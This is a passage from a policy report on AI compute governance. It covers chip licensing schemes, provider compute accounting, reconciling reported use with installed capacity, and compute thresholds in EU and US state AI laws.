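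None of the three would stop every attacker. Ansari proposes a more modest standard, that evasion should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance does, and that a state's attempt at evasion should leave traces inspectors can find. The flexHEG suits this standard best because inspectors can examine its enclosure. Only the firmware version could have reached many chips quickly.

### Who signs

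With a single issuer, the chip stores one public key and accepts licences from whoever holds the matching private key. This arrangement is the simplest but also the most fragile, because a thief who copied the private key could license every chip, however many security blocks each one had. In the embedded design the public key is part of the circuit, so the issuer could not replace it on chips already made.

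A chain of delegated keys would match the tiers more closely. An international body could sign a certificate for a national regulator's key, and the regulator could sign one for a compute provider's key. The provider would then license its own chips. Each chip would store only the international body's public key and check the signatures down the chain. The certificates could expire, and the regulator's certificate could restrict it to chips registered in its country.

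But a chip cannot check whether the provider has stayed within its quota. In the earlier example, a provider with 18 units promised its customers 30. If it signed licences for all 30, each chip would accept its own licence because it has no record of the others. One remedy would be to keep the provider's signing key in a sealed device that stops signing after 18 units until the regulator renews its allowance. Petrie leaves the choice of issuers open, so such an arrangement has yet to be designed.

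Several equal parties can share control through a quorum, in which at least k of n parties must sign. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure for firmware updates, the processor computes a short digital fingerprint of the update, counts the valid signatures on that fingerprint from different authorised parties, and accepts the update once the count reaches k. An update can change k or the list of parties.

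If k of n parties must sign each licence or update, raising k makes it easier to halt the chip's work and harder to change its rules. A licence expires, so the chip eventually halts if n − k + 1 parties refuse to sign a renewal. If three governments must all sign, any one of them can halt the work, but if only two of the three must sign, two have to refuse. Blocking an update leaves the old rules in place for as long as they remain valid.

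A quorum also affects reliability. Suppose each of the three governments' signing services is available on 99% of days, independently of the others. All three are available on about 97% of days, so requiring all three signatures would leave about 11 days a year without new licences. At least two are available on 99.97% of days, so a two-of-three quorum would fail on about one day in nine years.

### How much work one licence should cover

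At the H100's useful speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a licence for 10^21 FLOP would last 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. To be able to halt work within a day, an issuer would have to limit each licence to about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) and renew it daily. For a million chips, it would have to issue about 12 licences a second (1,000,000 ÷ 86,400).

The difference matters in an emergency. Suppose the issuer stops signing just after all 29,000 chips in the example of a 10^26 FLOP run have received new licences. With daily licences, the chips could perform another 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the run. With licences for 10^21 FLOP each, they could perform another 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 29% of the run.

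A computer can easily produce 12 signatures a second, but the embedded design needs many more because every block has its own nonce. With 1,000 blocks per chip, the issuer would have to sign about 12,000 times a second, and with 10,000 blocks about 116,000. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day, which would double these rates. Demand would also come in bursts. If a power cut restarted the 29,000-chip cluster, an issuer that could handle only 12 chips a second would need about 40 minutes to get it running again.

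Frequent renewal also makes every chip depend on the issuer's service and the connection to it. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or bring the licences to the site on a storage device. For data centres that have no outside connection for security reasons, Petrie and Aarne would send licences in through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. This works for licences with serial numbers, but a chip that uses nonces has to send them out first. Petrie puts this at about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is enough for some 600 nonces. A chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send 160 kilobytes, and a security officer would have to confirm that none of it was secret.

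A licence in FLOP sets an exact limit on how much work a chip can do, but only loosely limits when it does that work. A cluster at 20% utilisation could stretch the daily licence over two days. An owner who collected a licence every day for a month without using the chip could then run it for a month after the issuer stopped signing. The issuer can prevent this by requiring proof that the chip has used its last licence before signing the next. If the chip has a secure clock, the issuer could also make licences expire on a fixed date.

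### What a meter on one chip leaves out

If each of the 29,000 chips has used up a licence for 10^21 FLOP, together they may have trained one model with 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European Union's threshold. They may instead have trained 29,000 small models, or only answered users' questions. The meters would show the same numbers in all three cases.

Petrie and Aarne describe how a developer could hide a large training run. It might claim that 80% of a data centre serves users and 20% trains models while the whole site works on one training run. It might also present successive parts of a large run as unrelated runs. A limit on each chip's work therefore can't enforce a cap on each model, the kind of limit most of the proposals contain.

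In the flexHEG design, each guarantee processor would keep a list of all the chips whose work had contributed to its data, with a FLOP count for each. When a chip sent data to another, its processor would attach the list, and the recipient's processor would merge it with its own, keeping the higher count for any chip that appeared in both. Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list would instead show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

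The result is close to Aguirre's causal count, at least for work within the cluster, and does not depend on the developer's description of its jobs. Data from outside the cluster are harder to deal with because an earlier run may have produced them. Petrie and Aarne would have an auditor confirm where such data came from, or make the developer wait before using them. They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a wait of three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. The wait would also delay honest developers with new data, though small amounts could enter immediately.

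Even a perfect list would not show whether the work was training or inference. For that, the processor would have to follow the operations themselves. Petrie and Aarne prefer a method in which developers declare each operation and the processor recalculates a random sample of the results. They treat this as a research project and estimate that the language and checking system alone would take about 20 person-years. There are also some distinctions that no processor can make. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same on the chip whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

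### Chips already sold

Nobody can add new circuits to the millions of AI chips already in use, but a firmware update could add licensing to those with suitable security features, if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law or make it a condition for buying more chips, and that manufacturers make it a condition of the warranty. A chip could send a signed report to prove that it had the new firmware. These conditions would work for large companies that want to keep buying chips, but smugglers have no warranty to lose, so smuggled chips, which worry export officials most, would be the last to get the update.

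Some add-on hardware could also be installed in existing servers. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part to replace, because it already handles traffic between servers, and because companies other than the chip's maker can build one. An add-on is easier to detach than a circuit within the chip, so it would depend more on the enclosure.

Otherwise regulators would have to wait for new chips to displace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because the old chips would then make up a larger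 share of the total. The old chips would also still work for smaller jobs.

### Ratings and legislation

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates hardware mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". A mechanism "requires R&D" if it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Remote checks and licensing built on existing commercial security features | near-term |
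| The same, secure against a state with physical access | requires R&D |
| Metering on the chip | requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the hardware | requires R&D |
| Training licences enforced by hardware | requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | speculative |

The low rating for approval by several parties reflects Ansari's doubts about who would hold the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what happens when one of them does not answer. Counting the signatures is ordinary cryptography. Remote disablement faces a similar political problem, because few states would want another country to be able to switch off their data centres.

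Chip makers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also notes this incentive, but warns that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing the controls.

The US Congress has taken up a narrower measure against smuggling, the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a version that does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips within a year of enactment,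 to help verify whether anyone has diverted them. The definition is broad enough to include periodic visits by auditors. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Department of Commerce would also have to study further safeguards.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could implement the requirements. Foster had no written confirmation, and NVIDIA did not comment.

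*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, December 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass. The act is meant to establish where a chip is, and would not require anyone to measure or license the chip's work. If the Department of Commerce chose electronic location checks over audits, chips would need a secure identity and a way to sign messages. Offline licensing also needs a secure identity, as well as a protected meter, a mechanism that halts the chip, and an issuer with the legal power to refuse a licence.

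## Adding up reports and checking them against installed capacity

Until chips have built-in meters, an authority has to learn about compute use from operators' reports. The authority tests these reports mainly by checking whether the work they describe matches the number of chips installed.

### What a compute provider can count

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al.) uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used on a cluster, in one workload or in all of them. No single workload can exceed the customer's total, so a customer who used 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year can't have trained a 10^25 FLOP model with that provider that year. The provider can establish this without looking at the customer's code or data.

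This clears most customers, but it is little use for the largest developers. At 40% utilisation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI would perform 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for 220 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The provider would have to break that total down by workload to find out whether it included even one such run.

One of the two ways to estimate the total is theoretical. It applies the hardware method to billing records, which customers can hardly falsify, and assumes a figure for utilisation. The result is rough. For example, Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but these figures multiply to about 1.6 × 10^26.

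An empirical estimate uses measurements from the machines. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, and a provider can also measure memory traffic, the data passing between servers, or electricity use. Electricity use is the easiest to meter from outside, but a chip's power draw doesn't rise in proportion to its work, so the provider has to calibrate the estimate for each type of device. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that many already collect such measurements to improve their services.

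The same measurements help to tell training from inference. A very large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. Researchers have trained classifiers on a public data set of more than 3,000 workloads from an MIT supercomputer, and reached 95% accuracy in telling ten model architectures apart. Separating training from inference is a different task, and the researchers ran most of the workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than in a commercial data centre. A 5% error rate may also be too high, since it would mislabel 50 of every 1,000 large workloads and lead to some false reports to a regulator. Heim and colleagues would therefore ask customers to declare what they are running, use the classifier to check the declarations, and investigate when its result is uncertain.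 A customer could still disguise a training run by changing its pattern, though this would probably slow the run.

All this assumes that the provider and the developer are separate companies, but Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such internal use as if it were a customer's, which would close a loophole. The company would then be reporting on itself, though, and the regulator would lose the independent check that makes provider reports attractive.

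### Linking one customer's accounts

The upper limit applies only to compute from a single provider. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s from each of three providers for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, each provider records about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the developer has used about 1.04 × 10^26 in total. If the law required a report at 10^26 FLOP, no provider would see a reason to file one, because each would have recorded only about a third of the total.

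The developer could also work in sequence, renting 30,000 chips from the first provider for 33 days, then moving the unfinished model to the second and later to the third. Each provider would again record about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer with 30,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, so each provider would have grounds to ask questions after the first day. The rate is less helpful when the developer splits the work in parallel, because each provider sees only 10,000 chips. In that case, the best technical clue is the traffic entering and leaving each cluster, since the three clusters have to exchange results during training.

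Adding up the customer's use across all providers is a more reliable remedy, but it requires knowing that the three accounts belong to the same customer. Providers already hold names, payment details, tax numbers and internet addresses, but customers can fake much of this, and one developer can open accounts through several subsidiaries. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking. A provider would investigate who ultimately owns or controls the customer, if necessary by commissioning an intelligence report. This is affordable because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

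The providers would also have to record owners in the same form so that their records could be matched. A regulator is better placed to do the matching than the providers, which compete and would be reluctant to share customer lists. In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but this would not have helped to link an American developer's accounts.

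Proposals for international agreements pay little attention to this step. Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, five include reports of compute use, two include identity checks by providers, and only *A Narrow Path* includes both. The omission matters less in a plan with on-site inspectors, such as Scher and colleagues', but a regime that relies mainly on reports also needs identity checks.

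### Balancing reported use against capacity

Reports can also be false or incomplete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task of checking them into two main parts. Inspectors have to verify that the declared uses of compute follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. An undeclared use might take place in a data centre that the inspectors know about or in one that they don't. Finding unknown data centres is a problem for intelligence and surveillance, but for the known ones an inspector can compare what the chips could have done with what their owner says they did:

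capacity × time × utilisation = declared training + declared inference + idle time + unexplained remainder

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed the chips reach while they are working. Idle time is counted as the operations the chips would otherwise have performed. If utilisation is instead averaged over the whole year, it already accounts for idle time, so the idle term must be removed from the right-hand side. Declared training has to include experiments and failed runs. A site that also runs scientific simulations or renders graphics needs another term for that work.

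The left-hand side comes from the number of chips and independent evidence of how hard they worked. In one of the six verification approaches that Baker and colleagues describe, AI servers would be fitted with power meters and similar sensors. Physically secured computers would rerun parts of the declared work to test whether it produced the claimed results, and inspectors would then compare the declared total with an estimate based on the sensor readings. Companies might be able to add this equipment to chips they already own, but someone would first have to design tamper-proof enclosures, build trusted clusters for the reruns, and work out how much utilisation and power to expect from a given workload. Baker and colleagues list all of these problems as unsolved, and expect that a determined state could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

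The reruns are necessary because the remainder can be zero even when the declarations are false. If a developer declares a secret training run as inference, the equation still balances. The developer can also keep a run out of the declarations by understating utilisation. If its chips run at 42% of peak speed and it persuades the inspector that the figure is 40%, nearly 5% of the work is missing from both sides of the equation.

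### How much a 1% error can hide

Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation each performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the site's yearly total is

10^5 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

An error of 1% in this total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The owner could secretly train a model that reaches the threshold, and an inspector would find no more unexplained compute than an ordinary measurement error could produce.

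In practice, 1% would be a very good result. Mistaking 42% utilisation for 40% produces an error of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and utilisation in published training runs has ranged from 21% to 56%. Idle time is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, idle periods and maintenance keep the average power consumption of large AI data centres at 60 to 80% of capacity. An owner who claimed that its chips were idle for 40% of the year, when they were idle for only 20%, would hide 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Power metering should reveal a false claim of that size, because working chips draw considerably more power than idle ones, but it would be much less useful for detecting a false claim of 1%.

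Inspectors can detect hidden runs more easily by balancing the accounts for less compute at a time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would be 8% of its work, well above a 1% error. Balancing the large site's accounts every month also helps if the run is quick. The site performs about 10^26 FLOP in a month, so a run of 10^25 FLOP completed within that month would be about 10% of the total. If the owner spread the run over the whole year, it would be only 0.8% of each month's work, which is again within the error.

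Adding up larger amounts has the opposite effect. The table below assumes that every data centre has 100,000 H100s and that the error at each one has a standard deviation of 1%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the sum grows with the square root of the number of sites. If all the sites share the same error, the error in the sum grows in proportion to the number of sites.

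| Level | H100s | Work in a year (FLOP) | Error if independent (FLOP) | Error if shared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Provider with 10 sites | 1 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Country with 50 sites | 5 million | 6.3 × 10^28 | 8.9 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| World with 200 sites | 20 million | 2.5 × 10^29 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

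If errors are independent, the world total is accurate to about 0.07%, but that error is still as large as 17 or 18 runs of 10^25 FLOP. Shared errors are worse and quite likely. If inspectors everywhere use the same utilisation model or the same kind of sensor, a flaw in it affects every site in the same direction. For example, NVIDIA's data sheets give a "sparse" speed for the H100 that is twice its "dense" speed, so an authority that used the sparse figure by mistake would double its estimate of every H100's capacity.

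Remainders can also cancel out when summed. If one site has 5 × 10^25 FLOP more than its owner can explain and another has 5 × 10^25 less, their provider's combined remainder is zero. An authority should therefore check each site's balance separately and pass the individual remainders upwards along with the total.

### The comparison with nuclear material

For decades, nuclear inspectors have checked plants that process plutonium by adding the material each plant received during a period to its opening stock, then subtracting what it shipped out and what it still held at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Inspectors therefore compare it with the measurement error they would expect if no material had been diverted.

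Large plutonium plants pose the same difficulty as large data centres, because even a small percentage error is a large amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, roughly enough for ten bombs.

Even a remainder somewhat above the error isn't proof of theft. Suppose inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm at an honest site and want to catch 95% of real diversions. If errors are normally distributed, the alarm threshold must be about 1.65 standard deviations, and inspectors can catch a diversion that reliably only if it is at least about 3.3 standard deviations. That is about 260 kilograms at the plant and 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the data centre with 100,000 H100s, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An inspector who relied only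 on the yearly balance could therefore miss the training of a model that size.

Because of this weakness, nuclear inspectors also use seals, cameras and visits. Baker and colleagues would similarly combine the technical checks on AI with interviews, whistleblower protection and national intelligence, so that a developer that hid a run within the measurement error would still have to keep its staff quiet.

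Compute accounting is harder than nuclear accounting in one respect, because past computation cannot be measured again. Nuclear inspectors who doubt a plutonium figure can stop the plant and reweigh the stock. Compute inspectors can recount the chips, but they cannot go back and measure how heavily the chips were used last March. They have to rely on sensor records from the time, or on saved copies of the model and data that let them repeat part of the work. If the owner has lost these records, any gap between reported use and installed capacity may never be explained.

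An agreement therefore has to specify in advance what happens when a remainder is too large and nobody can explain it. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a violation if a party refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a violation. This would give owners a strong reason to keep good records, but it doesn't settle the case of an owner who cooperates fully and still can't account for 2% of its work.

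### Confidentiality and lost detail

A competitor who saw a provider's records could tell when a developer had started a large training run, how many chips it was using, and perhaps when the model would be ready. Governments would also worry about sending such records to an international body where a rival state has a seat.

Aggregated accounting reduces this risk because each tier passes on sums instead of individual records. Heim and colleagues recommend aggregated and anonymised figures for general policy. The provider could keep the detailed records, and regulators would obtain them only for enforcement or legal proceedings. They compare this with selective tax audits, in which the authority can examine a suspicious case closely without constantly examining everyone.

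The detail disappears in stages:

| Report | What it contains | What the recipient can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to provider | purpose and size of each workload | the developer's use of other providers |
| Provider to regulator | total and peak rate for each large customer | individual workloads |
| Regulator to international body | national total | customers, and how much went into any one model |

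A national total is enough to check a quota on a country's total compute if the underlying reports are correct, but it is nearly useless for checking a cap on each model's training compute. A total of 3 × 10^28 FLOP could include 300 training runs of 10^26 FLOP or none of that size. To check such a cap, an international body would have to trust the national regulators or see some of their records.

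Totals also protect large companies less than small ones. If a country has two providers and its regulator publishes their combined use, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Since a few companies own most AI compute, many national totals would have this problem. The largest developer's work might be fairly easy to guess from such a total, even though a university's project would be too small to detect.

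A regulator could keep more useful detail by sending a few anonymous figures with the total, such as the largest amount of compute any one customer used and the largest number of chips that worked together. The international body could then see that a customer had passed a limit and ask for that customer's records. It would still miss a developer that split its work between two countries, unless the two regulators compared their customers' identities.

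Cryptography may eventually reduce the conflict between confidentiality and detailed reporting. Some processors, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which a customer could use to prove a fact about a workload to a regulator without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues think this might work for proving how much compute a training run used. In 2024, however, they described that use as less well explored than auditing finished models, and nobody had fully tested it under commercial conditions. For now, an authority that wants to know about individual models needs access to confidential records.

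### How much capacity is known

Every balance starts with a count of chips. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey therefore include a registry of chip locations, one of the most popular measures they found. No such international registry exists, so the best public substitute is Epoch AI's estimates, compiled from company accounts, analysts' reports and satellite images.

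Using these estimates, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. (They write "chips", but the figures appear to be H100-equivalents, so the number of physical devices differs.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to owners in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that a more thorough search could trace much of this too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 126 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

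Even the counts of traced chips are less certain than they look. The top of Epoch AI's range for chip sales is usually about twice the bottom, and the ranges make no explicit allowance for chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China. It also counts most chips when the manufacturer books the revenue, which may be when they reach the company that assembles the servers. Installing them in a data centre can take weeks or months more. When capacity is compared with use, chips that are still in their boxes would look idle, or would appear as a large unexplained remainder if the owner forgot to report them.

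Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located facilities with 15% of the world total, but this share probably dates from November 2025. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Coverage has since grown quickly, to 44% across 86 sites in September 2026 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*) and 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79% (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). The rest is missing mostly because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, not because the sites are secret.

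Public sources are also imprecise about the sites they do cover. When Epoch AI has no direct figure for a site, it identifies the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimates how much power the computers can draw, and infers the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases. Its estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched a permit for a Google site in Nebraska, but the researchers at first mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. They expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure four times out of five.

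If an outside estimate puts a site at 100,000 H100s but could be off by a factor of 1.4, the site may have anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000. The extra 40,000 chips at the upper end could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for fifty runs of 10^25 FLOP each. Inspectors can therefore use outside estimates to detect an owner that declares only half of its chips, but the estimates are far too imprecise for them to find one hidden run by comparing reported compute with installed capacity. For that, they would have to count chips on the site or track them from the factory.

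Information about who uses the chips is scarcer still, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30% of all those sold. Only OpenAI had disclosed its capacity over time, as electrical power, and its low and high estimates still differ by nearly a million H100-equivalents. Over a year at 40% utilisation, that difference amounts to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its machines between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. Billing records would narrow the range for OpenAI considerably, but they would help less with Google DeepMind because Google itself would have to work out how its machines are divided.

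## Reporting thresholds for training and inference

If everyone who used AI chips had to file detailed accounts, most of the reports would describe harmless work. Governments therefore set thresholds, amounts of compute above which a developer has to report or meet other duties. The thresholds in current AI laws count the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it afterwards (inference), although developers increasingly use inference to get better results.

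### Thresholds on a model, a cluster or a customer

A threshold on a model is based on the number of operations used to train it, whether the developer used its own data centre or rented time from several providers. The developer supplies this number, which is difficult to calculate and check. The threshold also misses small models that are dangerous in one field. The Institute for Law and AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. When researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly.

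A cluster threshold is based on the speed of the machines, so an authority can learn where large training runs could happen before anyone starts one. US Executive Order 14110 set it at 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. But a slower cluster can do the same total number of operations by running for longer. For example, 29,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, with a combined peak of 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than a third of the order's cluster threshold. The order would have covered that run only through its separate threshold for models. Cluster rules may need to count memory as well as speed, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends.

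A customer threshold applies to the compute that one customer rents in a given period. It is useful for tracking developers that own no data centres, but it does not cover companies that train on their own chips, and customers can stay below it by splitting their work among providers.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union and California have thresholds in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

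| Law | Training compute | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10^25 FLOP | Commission can also designate smaller models | in force |
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 operations | fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | above 10^26 operations | same as California | from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | above 10^26 operations | same as California | from January 2027 |
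| US Executive Order 14110 | above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | separate threshold for clusters | revoked January 2025 |

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

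Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be reasonably sure, one to three weeks before the main training run begins, that it will cross the threshold. They recommend a first notice earlier, when the developer decides how much compute to use, typically three to four weeks before training. A fuller notice would follow training, and another would come when the model is final. Some early notices would turn out to be wrong, but notifying early would give the regulator time to prepare its tests.

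The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish a short report when it releases the model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model. Only Illinois will require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois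 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

These state laws use compute to determine which companies they cover but collect little information about it. California requires a release report to include the model's languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The disclosure statement New York requires from large developers identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Neither document would help an inspector check reported compute use against installed chips. The European rules are closer to compute accounting because they require providers to document how much compute they used for training.

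The revenue test also leaves some well-funded companies with only the lighter duties. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 29,000-chip run would cost about $140 million, which a start-up could pay with investors' money before it had any revenue.

New York's original act had a different financial test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. Under this test, the amount of compute that triggers the law rises as chips get cheaper. If the price fell to $1 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $70 million and fall outside the law. New York dropped the cost test when it aligned its definitions with California's.

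A single federal threshold may eventually replace these state laws. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would create a uniform national standard with duties that depend on the developer's size.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it, as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider.

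The rule spares the many businesses that adapt a model for their own customers, but it lets companies modify large models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the Act presumes that a new model has high-impact capabilities. A company may use up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama, and up to twice the threshold to modify a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The original provider keeps its own duties, but it may know nothing about a modification made by someone who downloaded the weights.

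Several companies could also modify a model in turn. If each of three companies adds 30% to the compute used to produce the model it receives, the last version will have taken about 2.2 times as much compute as the first (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). None of the three would count as a provider unless the regulator compares the last version with the first.

A more basic weakness is that the compute spent on a modification is a poor indicator of its effect, as the Tülu example showed. The Joint Research Centre, which commissioned the study by Erben and colleagues, has a separate study on classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour. Behavioural changes would be a better measure of the risk, but identifying them requires testing the modified models, which takes far more work than asking for a compute figure.

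American legislators have dealt with modifications differently. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a large model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, however large the original was. The three state laws add fine-tuning to the compute of the original run, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, a company that uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune somebody else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer.

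### Better methods and larger models

Developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found that improvements in language-model algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held, algorithms became about ten times as efficient (2^(30/9) ≈ 10) in the 30 months between June 2024, when the European Union adopted the AI Act, and December 2026. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would then be about as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP when the Act was adopted, so a threshold meant to catch the same capabilities would have to fall tenfold.

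Meanwhile, the number of models above any fixed threshold grows. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time the article appeared. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but that unnamed analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If 200 models qualified, a regulator able to examine only 20 thoroughly would have to examine them superficially or ignore most of them.

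The compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024, so a threshold meant to catch only the largest models would have to rise. At that rate, a threshold that kept pace with the frontier from June 2024 would have reached 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026, at least 300 times higher than the 10^24 FLOP needed to catch the same capabilities. The gap may be somewhat smaller, since OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but no single threshold can both catch only the largest models and keep catching the same capabilities.

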